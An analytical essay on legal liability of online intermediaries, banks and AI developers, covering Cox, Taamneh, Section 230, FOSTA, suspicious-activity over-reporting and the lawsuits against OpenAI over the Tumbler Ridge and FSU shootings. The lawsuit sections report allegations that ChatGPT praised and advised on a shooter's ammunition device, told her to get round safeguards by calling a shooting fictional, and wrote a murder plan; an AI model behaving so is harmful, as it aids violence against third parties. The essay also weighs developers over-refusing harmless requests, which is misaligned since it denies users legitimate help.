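Sony and other record companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider that could identify the accounts people were using to infringe. In 2013 and 2014, they had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices giving the internet addresses from which people were sharing music. Under its 13-strike policy, Cox warned subscribers repeatedly before it would consider closing their accounts. According to Ochoa, Cox closed only 32 accounts for repeat infringement in those two years, while it cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills.

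A federal appeals court held in an earlier case that Cox had enforced its policy too weakly to qualify for the DMCA's safe harbour. Stohr recounts in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that in 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works. These were statutory damages, which a jury can award without measuring the owner's actual loss. A provider facing damages this large might well close the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong.

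The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, cancelled the award in February 2024 and ordered a new trial on damages. It found that Cox was not vicariously liable, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed, so Cox did not profit directly from the infringement. But it upheld the finding of contributory liability, because Cox had kept serving particular customers whom it expected to infringe again.

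The Supreme Court reversed that decision on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Writing for seven of them, Justice Thomas held that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing certain customers will probably infringe again is not enough. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

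Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept open the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting. They warned that under the majority's rule, access providers would have no realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew about their users, and so would not need the safe harbour. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to follow the DMCA's rules anyway for extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*).

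Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a continuing service like a product. The Court had ruled in 1984 that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some buyers used for illegal copying. Sony had no further dealings with its customers after the sale and could not know which of them would infringe, whereas Cox knew which accounts were involved and could stop serving them. The majority gave no weight to this power to withdraw service, the same power that led Kraakman to consider gatekeepers as targets for liability.

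There was a good argument for leniency, however. Closing a household's account because a son shared music can prevent his parents from working and his sister from doing her homework. Another shared song does little harm by comparison. The case for cutting off a customer is much stronger if he uses the connection to extort money from hospitals.

### How much help is too much?

The Supreme Court had taken a similar approach to terrorism in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack because they knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it.

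The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their programs recommended its videos the same way as any others. That service had no close connection to the nightclub attack. To be liable for aiding and abetting, a company must consciously take part in the wrong and try to make it succeed. The concurring justices in *Cox* relied on *Taamneh* for the requirement that the defendant commit an "affirmative act" intending to facilitate the offence.

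In *Taamneh*, the Court suggested that a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with an attack. An AI system that gives a user detailed instructions for his particular crime helps him more directly than a website that stores his video. But the developer may not know about that exchange, and may know only in general that some users are criminals, much as Twitter did.

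Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, expects lawyers to cite *Cox* in disputes over AI systems that do harm they were not designed to do. *Cox* would help developers most in copyright cases, and *Taamneh* concerned aiding and abetting under a federal anti-terrorism law. Neither decision rules out a negligence claim against a developer, because the victim does not have to prove that the developer wanted the user to succeed.

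### Immunity for everything else

Before 1996, an internet company could increase its legal risk by moderating what users posted. Lichtman and Posner describe two cases that created this problem. In 1991, a court compared CompuServe to a newsstand, which is not liable for a libel it has no reason to know about. Four years later, another court held that Prodigy was strictly liable as a publisher because it deleted some messages from its bulletin boards.

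Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It forbids treating an internet company as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, and separately protects companies that remove offensive material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that this immunity applies even after a victim has complained. The court feared that companies would otherwise delete messages whenever anyone objected. Lichtman and Posner think this fear was exaggerated, since a bookshop doesn't become liable just because one customer calls a book libellous.

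This immunity can leave a victim with nobody to sue. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), college athletes secretly filmed in locker rooms sued the companies that hosted the websites selling the tapes. The sellers vanished, as the athletes had expected. The court ruled for the hosts, partly because the common law seldom requires anyone to protect strangers. Lichtman and Posner agree with the result because a host could not easily distinguish those tapes from lawful videos, but they object to reasoning that would excuse a host even when it could easily detect the unlawful ones.

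### FOSTA

Courts also applied Section 230 to Backpage, the largest American site for sex advertisements, when trafficked children sued it. In 2018, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed Section 230 immunity for some claims against sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. The act also made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties if the operator recklessly disregards the site's contribution to trafficking.

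Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate passing the bill in March 2018, before the president signed it. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The ads were free, so Craigslist gave up no fees. People looking for dates and any traffickers who had used the section all lost a place to advertise.

Federal authorities seized Backpage in April 2018, a few days before FOSTA became law. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the seizure and the new law together led many operators of similar sites to move abroad and adopt more complicated payment systems, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. Lichtman and Posner had warned in 2004 that criminals could route their attacks through whichever country regulated the internet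 least. A law that reaches only domestic gatekeepers may therefore close the more cautious sites while the worst ones continue to operate abroad.

Prosecutors had used the new offence only once by 2021, and told GAO that it was new and that they had succeeded with older laws. *New GAO Report confirms* (2021), by Fight for the Future, which campaigned against FOSTA, quotes GAO's finding that no victim had won civil damages under the new provision. The group calls the law a disaster, but Gretta Goodwin, who was responsible for the GAO report, told the online magazine Filter that three years might be too short to judge it. FOSTA may also have had an effect despite the lack of prosecutions. Craigslist reacted before anyone could bring a case, much as bars in Texas seem to have become more careful as soon as victims filed lawsuits.

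FOSTA may also have made prostitution more dangerous, though the evidence does not establish by how much. According to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, studies suggest that people who sold sex lost the sites they had used to advertise and communicate, and that some had to work on the street instead. Backpage closed the same month FOSTA took effect, so comparing conditions before and after April 2018 cannot easily separate their effects. Nobody has a full list of people who sell sex to sample at random, and those the change harmed most may be the hardest to find or the most eager to answer.

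### When liability leads to overblocking

The DMCA and FOSTA both make liability depend partly on what a company knows, but they require different kinds of knowledge. A copyright notice identifies one file, and the host can protect itself by removing only that file. Nobody gave Craigslist a list of the ads that traffickers had placed. It could guess that there were some, but it did not know when a court would call it reckless to keep the section open. Closing the whole section was the surest way to avoid the risk. A knowledge requirement therefore limits overblocking much better when it refers to a particular item rather than a general danger.

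The cost of checking matters for the same reason. If Craigslist could have recognised traffickers' ads cheaply, it could have removed only those. Copyright notices make suspicious files easier to find, but the host still doesn't know whether each complaint is correct. A host that receives millions of notices may find it cheaper to obey them all than to employ people to read them.

A company may be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how much it would lose by restricting what users can do. Cox lost a monthly fee every time it closed a paying customer's account, which helps to explain why it closed so few. A search engine that drops one link, or a university that blocks one website, loses almost nothing. An AI developer can refuse requests or close accounts. It usually loses less by refusing one request than by closing a paying user's account, so liability will probably make it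 refuse many harmless requests before it bans many harmless users. Users of free chatbots have less protection from bans because they pay no fee.

An AI developer also has no equivalent of the record companies, which searched for infringing files at their own expense. A person who finds a sexual image of herself online can also tell the website where it is. But the future victim of a fraud or a shooting does not know that anyone is planning it, so she cannot warn the developer. If developers were liable only for plans they knew about, most of that knowledge would come from their own monitoring, so they could reduce their liability by monitoring less. Hamdani's solution is to combine liability for known wrongs with a legal duty to do a set amount of monitoring.

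## Banks and money-laundering reports

American banks already have a duty of this kind. They must identify their customers, monitor their transactions, and report suspicious behaviour to the government. A bank can pay heavy penalties for failing to report a criminal but none for reporting an innocent person. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that this imbalance can make banks report so many people that the reports stop being useful.

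### What banks must do

The system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-laundering programmes, such as staff training and independent audits, according to a proposed rule by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026). The PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programmes compulsory and required banks to identify their customers. A bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the customer's identity.

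Banks report every cash transaction above $10,000. To avoid these reports, launderers split large sums into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. Since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a customer's behaviour suggests a crime. Takáts explains that the law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot learn a simple rule for avoiding detection.

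Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports, and forbids it to tell them about the report. The bank may keep serving these customers after reporting them. BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large collection of suspicious activity reports, reported that banks could go on processing suspicious payments and profiting from them with little fear of prosecution.

Penalties for failing to monitor and report have grown much larger since Takáts wrote, when AmSouth Bank's $50 million was a large sum. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three firms, including TD Bank, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a stockbroker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

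### How extra reports hide the criminals

In Takáts's model, a bank that monitors a transaction receives a noisy signal, one that is usually right but sometimes wrong. A weak signal makes laundering unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The bank then decides whether to file a report, but it cannot convey in a short report how strong its suspicion is. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank failed to report.

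Let q be the probability of laundering after a weak clue, I the chance that the government discovers it without a report, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank reports even weak suspicions if

qIF > c.

With a moderate fine, the bank reports only strong suspicions, so investigators know whom to investigate. As the fine rises, the bank starts reporting weak suspicions to protect itself. In the extreme case it reports everyone, which gives investigators no more information than reporting no one. Takáts proves that prosecutions then fall to the level they would reach without any reports, while society still pays for the monitoring and paperwork. But if the fine is too low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all.

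The following numbers are invented. A bank has 1,000,000 customers, and 500 of them launder money. The bank spends $5 million a year on monitoring. It marks 2,000 customers as highly suspicious, of whom 400 are launderers, and another 18,000 as slightly suspicious, of whom 60 are launderers. The remaining 40 launderers look like everyone else. Each report costs the bank $100. The police discover 5% of unreported launderers through other evidence, and have time to investigate 1,000 reports.

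| Fine per missed launderer | Reports | Launderers reported | Launderers found in 1,000 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0 (no monitoring) | 0 | 0 |
| $500,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| $1,000,000 | 20,000 | 460 | 23 |
| $1,000,000, plus a $100 charge per report | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |

When the fine doubles from $500,000 to $1,000,000, banks file ten times as many reports but identify only 15% more launderers. Since the police cannot tell strong suspicions from weak ones, their investigations find 23 launderers instead of 200.

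### Moderate fines and a charge for each report

Takáts recommends lower fines. In the example, any fine between about $260,000 and $600,000 makes the bank monitor its customers without reporting the slightly suspicious ones. He also suggests that supervisors promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines.

Sometimes no fine by itself can make a bank both monitor and report selectively. If monitoring cost $15 million, a fine high enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report weak suspicions. In such cases Takáts would also charge the bank for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative. With a charge of $100 per report, a fine of $1,000,000 would again produce only the 2,000 useful reports. The government could return the money from the charge to the banking industry as a whole, so banking need not become more expensive overall.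 Technology that makes reports cheaper has the opposite effect to the charge, since it removes a reason to be selective.

His most surprising result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, so it is more likely to discover what a bank missed, and the same fine deters the bank more. The result depends on his assumption that only strong suspicions are worth reporting. If the crime is a massacre, the police may reasonably want to hear about weaker suspicions too.

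Takáts's evidence covers the years up to 2004. The number of SARs filed by banks rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the model but does not prove it. Prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN started fining banks for unfiled SARs, although other penalties were already rising. People in banking and government told GAO that reports grew between 2000 and 2007 mainly because of automated monitoring and well-publicised penalties.

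More pressure does not always produce worse reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections made Italian banks report more, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model if the banks had been reporting too little.

### How investigators use the reports

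Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with one of these filings, usually a SAR. But in 88.6% of the cases it opened, somebody had filed at least one report about the main suspect. Government users searched the data nearly 64 million times that year (FinCEN).

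Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of suspicious activity reports (SARs) that prove useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that about 4% of more than 640,000 SARs from 2017 led to any follow-up by law enforcement. This may be too low, since a bank may not learn that an investigator has read its report. The Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement agencies had looked at about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023.

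*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the reporting system does not work. Anthony's figure of 275 investigations is an estimate for the IRS alone and leaves out those that other agencies began. His argument about privacy is stronger. If the reports mostly help after the police already suspect someone, the police could get a warrant for that person's bank records instead of collecting millions of other people's.

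The figures suggest that investigators mainly use SARs to learn more about people they have already noticed. That makes over-reporting less damaging than in Takáts's model, because reports about other people hardly hinder an agent who is searching for a particular name. Over-reporting matters much more when a report is supposed to alert the police to someone new.

### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can also avoid trouble by closing an account, an option that Takáts's model leaves out. Bankers call it "de-risking" when they drop a whole category of customers, such as money-transfer companies or charities that work in war zones. Figures on closures by category are scarce, but in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley* (2025), the Treasury official complained that banks file reports of suspected structuring on businesses they know to be legitimate,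 and that some banks then drop these customers. For example, a restaurant that deposits $9,000 in cash every night can look like a launderer keeping deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Banks lose the least by closing small accounts. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites the Bank Policy Institute's estimate that a suspicious activity report takes a bank about 21 hours, ten times the official figure. If that is roughly right, one report can cost a bank more than it earns from a small shop's account in a year.

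Account closures are another reason to prefer a lower fine to a charge for reports. In the invented example, 17,940 of the 18,000 slightly suspicious customers are honest. With a fine of $500,000, the bank's expected fine for keeping one of these customers is about $83. With a fine of $1,000,000, it is $167, so the bank files a report for $100 instead. If the government adds the $100 charge, a report costs $200, so the bank stops reporting these customers and closes any of their accounts that earn less than the $167 expected fine. The charge helps the police, but the lower fine gives them the same reports and leads the bank to close fewer honest customers' accounts.

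### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have begun to address over-reporting. In October 2025, they said that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a SAR (America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*). Hurley had complained that banks were keeping more and more paperwork to justify such decisions. The change works a little like Takáts's charge, because it makes not reporting less burdensome relative to reporting.

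An April 2026 proposal resembles his fine-free period. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, FinCEN would generally penalise it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director described much the same policy in 2014, so the effect may be small. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

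Other changes reduce what banks and businesses must disclose. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. In September, the Treasury Secretary said he might raise the thresholds for both kinds of report and consider how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). In November, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to recheck a business's owners each time it opens another account (Gayed, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, 2026).

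Regulators also want banks to be more open with customers. A joint statement in September 2026 confirmed that a bank may tell a customer it closed his account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists (Morrison Foerster). This gives an honest customer a chance to explain himself.

### Identifying AI users

A law could similarly require AI developers to check who their users are. This would help victims and the police find a wrongdoer, but victims still could not collect damages from one who has no money. Identification therefore deters people more if they have property to lose or fear prison.

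A developer that knows who owns each account would also be harder to evade. A criminal can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts, much as a launderer splits a deposit, but the developer can link the questions to one person. The criminal may still borrow someone else's identity or switch to an open-weight model, which he can run without an account. Similarly, the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research showing that rules against money laundering in one part of the world can push it into others.

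The duty would probably have to stop at the developer's own customers. In June 2026, American agencies proposed identification rules for companies that issue stablecoins, a kind of digital money. They limited the duty to the issuer's direct customers and called a "global" duty unfeasible (Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). An AI developer that sells access to a travel agency is in a similar position, since the agency's customers never open an account with the developer.

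The loss of privacy would be greater than at a bank. A bank statement may show that someone paid a clinic, while a chatbot conversation may describe the illness, the marriage and the fear of losing a job. A stolen database of conversations would be far more harmful if it included users' names. Some people would stop asking for advice, including those who need it most. A law could limit this damage by requiring identification only for dangerous capabilities.

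### Referring threats to the police

OpenAI already refers some users to the police. If developers had to pay whenever they missed an attacker, but owed nothing to people they wrongly reported, they would have the same incentive to report too many people as the bank in Takáts's model.

Attackers are so rare that even accurate monitoring would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Monitoring flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. That produces about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each attacker flagged. If staff read the flagged conversations, dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80 of the attackers, the police receive about 1,080 names, and about 7% of them belong to attackers. Fear of liability would cause harm at this review stage, because staff would report cases they would otherwise dismiss.

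For comparison, GAO (2026) found that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments, its preliminary inquiries, from 2018 through 2024, or roughly 18,000 a year. About 14% of those in the categories used for following up leads became investigations. A single developer that referred everyone its software flagged could therefore create more than five times the FBI's usual work. The ten largest filers account for about 45% of all SARs (FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*), and a few companies would probably dominate AI referrals as well.

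A false alarm about an AI user would also do more harm than one about a bank customer. Most suspicious activity reports sit in a database, and the customer never learns of them. A warning about a planned shooting may bring armed officers that night to the home of a novelist or a teenager who made a bad joke.

Damages for a missed attack could easily be high enough to cause over-reporting. After a shooting, the police usually search the attacker's phone, so they are likely to discover what he told a chatbot. In the bank example, the police discover only 5% of unreported launderers, and the bank reports weak suspicions once the fine exceeds $600,000. If the police discovered all of them, a fine above $30,000 would be enough. Damages for a single death can reach millions of dollars. A legislature can lower a fine to improve the reports, but lowering damages leaves the victim's family with less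 compensation.

A negligence rule could reduce this conflict. Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank, whereas a developer that stores conversations can show a court what its staff saw. The court could then excuse a reasonable decision not to call the police. But hindsight may bias jurors, who will read the conversation knowing that the user went on to kill someone. The developer can also send the police the relevant passages instead of only a name, which helps them separate strong suspicions from weak ones but exposes more of the user's private life.

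Any legal protection for referrals should cover only the decision to refer. If it also excused a developer that kept helping the suspect, it would have the same weakness that BuzzFeed News described in banking.

A developer could also avoid difficult decisions by refusing to serve the people whose conversations require them. Security researchers, crime writers and people with violent or suicidal thoughts would be obvious candidates to lose their accounts. Losing a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a bank account, because other chatbots are available. That would change if developers shared their suspicions about users, as more than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to do, and other companies then refused a user whom one had wrongly banned.

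## Shootings and the lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who was writing about gun violence. The company closed her account but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI now faces lawsuits over that attack and over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. As of December 5, 2026, no court had decided in a reported ruling whether OpenAI owed the victims of either attack a duty of care.

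### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot her mother and younger brother at home on February 10, 2026. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counts another 27 wounded. The estate of an 18-year-old rarely has enough money to pay damages for even one death.

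OpenAI has admitted part of the plaintiffs' story. One of its vice-presidents told Canada's AI minister in a letter of February 26 that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and that staff had then considered referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. In April Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but he did not concede that the law required it to.

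The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended telling the police, and that leaders overruled the team (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. British Columbia blames Altman and other senior executives, and cites employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

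Families and victims filed the first seven of these suits in California in April. Thirty teachers, pupils and other survivors sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier said they sued because OpenAI had withdrawn from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province sued on September 21. It wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, a replacement school and mental health care, and it wants a court order changing how the company handles threats of violence.

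OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also said that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court therefore affects deterrence as well as compensation, because low awards weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm, as a cap on damages does.

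On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits then pending. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations just as it protects books and video games.

On December 3 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to seal all of Van Rootselaar's conversations and ordered their release on December 8, apart from those about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The magazine Mother Jones had already reported that, in some of them, ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reported that the chatbot told her she could get round its safeguards by describing a mass shooting as fictional. Corley called ChatGPT's responses a central issue in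 the cases, but she has made no finding that OpenAI was at fault.

### Florida State University

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and police arrested a student. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also relies on the First Amendment, which the widow says cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

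Reese Gourley, a student the gunman shot, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen of its affiliates in August 2026. He seeks compensation and punitive damages (Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and, in June, filed a consumer-protection suit. A federal judge sent that suit back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

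OpenAI staff read Van Rootselaar's conversations months before she attacked anyone, whereas in the Florida case the company denies that it could have known of any plan.

### A murder plot in North Carolina

James Gates sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2026 over his estranged wife's alleged attempt to poison him in 2025. He says ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that he was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police (Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*).

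Gates's complaint partly alleges that the chatbot helped create the motive. An earlier suit similarly alleges that a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT endorsed his paranoid beliefs (Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). In such cases, a report to the police may come too late. A chatbot that stopped agreeing with false beliefs might prevent the harm earlier, without anyone having to read the conversation. Gates also knows whom to blame, and his wife may own property, so the case for making OpenAI pay in her place is weaker than at Tumbler Ridge.

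Two other well-known suits raise different problems. In the suit Adam Raine's family filed in August 2025, the victim was the user himself, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. California's suit of November 16, 2026 concerns a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it does not depend on a user who cannot pay.

### Duty to warn

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers, but the best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff before he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten.

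Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

Even a licensed therapist has only a narrow duty. In 1980 the same court refused to hold a county liable for releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. A later statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether Van Rootselaar had named a target by June 2025. If she had written only about shootings in general, a human therapist might not have been liable either.

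A duty based on ChatGPT's role as a therapist could also backfire, because the developer could escape it by making the chatbot refuse to discuss people's feelings. Most of those who lost that help would be harmless. *Tarasoff* may have backfired too. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 paper and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients who expect their therapist to report them hide their thoughts or stay away. That seems a large effect given how few killers are in therapy, so other differences between the states may explain part of it.

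The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld an award against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The court held that the station owed the driver a duty of care, and that the First Amendment did not excuse the station. A duty of this kind would depend on what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar. A developer could meet it by improving the chatbot's answers, which intrudes on users less than reporting them does.

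### Foreseeability

OpenAI could foresee that some of its hundreds of millions of users would plan violence, since its rules forbid it. Predicting which user will attack, and when, is much harder. A court's decision may depend on whether it asks if OpenAI could have foreseen that some user would plan violence or that a particular user would carry out an attack.

If foreseeing violence in general is enough for liability, developers have a reason to take precautions that apply to everyone, such as refusing to help with attack plans. If a court requires warning signs from the particular user, only companies that notice such signs face liability. That requirement would help OpenAI in the Florida State cases, where it says it noticed nothing, and hurt it in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

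The eight months between the ban in June and the attack in February help OpenAI's defense, because few people who write violent messages kill anyone that much later. But the plaintiffs say Van Rootselaar used her second account to continue planning. Those later conversations could be much stronger evidence of danger, and OpenAI found the account only after the attack.

### Breach

A company breaches its duty if it takes less than due care. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to OpenAI's decision not to call the police, its failure to recognise a banned user, and the chatbot's answers. The burden of correcting each would have been different for OpenAI.

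Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack does $100 million of harm and that a report to the police has an even chance of preventing it. If one flagged user in 500 goes on to attack, each report prevents $100,000 of expected harm. That probably justifies a police visit, even though 499 visits are unnecessary. If the figure is one in 50,000, each report prevents only $1,000 of expected harm, and a needless visit by armed officers could easily do more damage than that.

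A rule that requires "credible and imminent" danger may therefore be too strict for mass shootings. But a court would have to judge OpenAI's threshold without the most important number, the proportion of flagged users who attack anyone, because nobody has published it.

The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, thinks the company should be judged by its processes and whether it followed them. This would partly protect it from being judged in hindsight, but it would also encourage developers to write rules that are easy to follow, unless courts could ask whether the rules were reasonable.

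The alleged recommendation by OpenAI's reviewers creates a similar difficulty. If courts treated overruling a recommendation as proof of carelessness, managers would approve every recommendation, and the police would receive more weak reports. A company might also tell its reviewers to stop putting their opinions in writing. Courts could avoid both outcomes by treating a recommendation as one piece of evidence and asking why the managers disagreed.

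O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its newer rules. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later precaution like this one to prove that the defendant was negligent. Without that rule, a company that had just caused an accident would have a reason to delay improving its safeguards.

### Causation when the user chose to kill

OpenAI did not commit the shootings, and courts once commonly held that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the victim's injury. Modern courts often hold otherwise when the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier act careless. A developer accused of ignoring a threatened shooting therefore cannot easily avoid liability by arguing that the shooter caused the harm.

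If intentional crimes always broke the chain of causation, developers would be liable for harm by careless users but not by malicious ones. They would then have no legal incentive to prevent harm in the cases where the wrongdoer is hardest to deter. If intentional crimes never broke the chain, a developer might owe damages for a crime even if its chatbot had contributed only one trivial fact. Where joint and several liability applies, it might owe the attacker's share as well.

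The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI's conduct made a difference. British Columbia says a call to the police would have averted the shooting. It must therefore show what the police would probably have done with a report in June 2025 and that the effect would have lasted until February. OpenAI argues in its motion that the trial should be moved because the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The motion also suggests that other institutions might have failed to stop the shooter after a warning.

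A Florida case suggests that a referral can work. OpenAI's software flagged a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who had described a plan to kill his former girlfriend, and the company reported him to the FBI. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that police arrested him in May 2026, about six days after the FBI passed on his conversations. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. But he had named his target and sent her threatening messages, which gave the police far more to act on than a general interest in mass shootings would. It is also impossible to know whether he would have carried out his plan.

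The usual standard of proof weakens the incentive to send uncertain warnings. A plaintiff must show that a warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If reports stop 40% of attacks, a developer that fails to send one may owe nothing, although ten such reports would prevent four attacks. If they stop 60%, it may owe full damages every time. Some courts deal with a similar problem in medical cases by awarding a share of the damages for a lost chance of recovery. Awarding 40% of the damages in the first case would give the developer roughly the right incentive to report.

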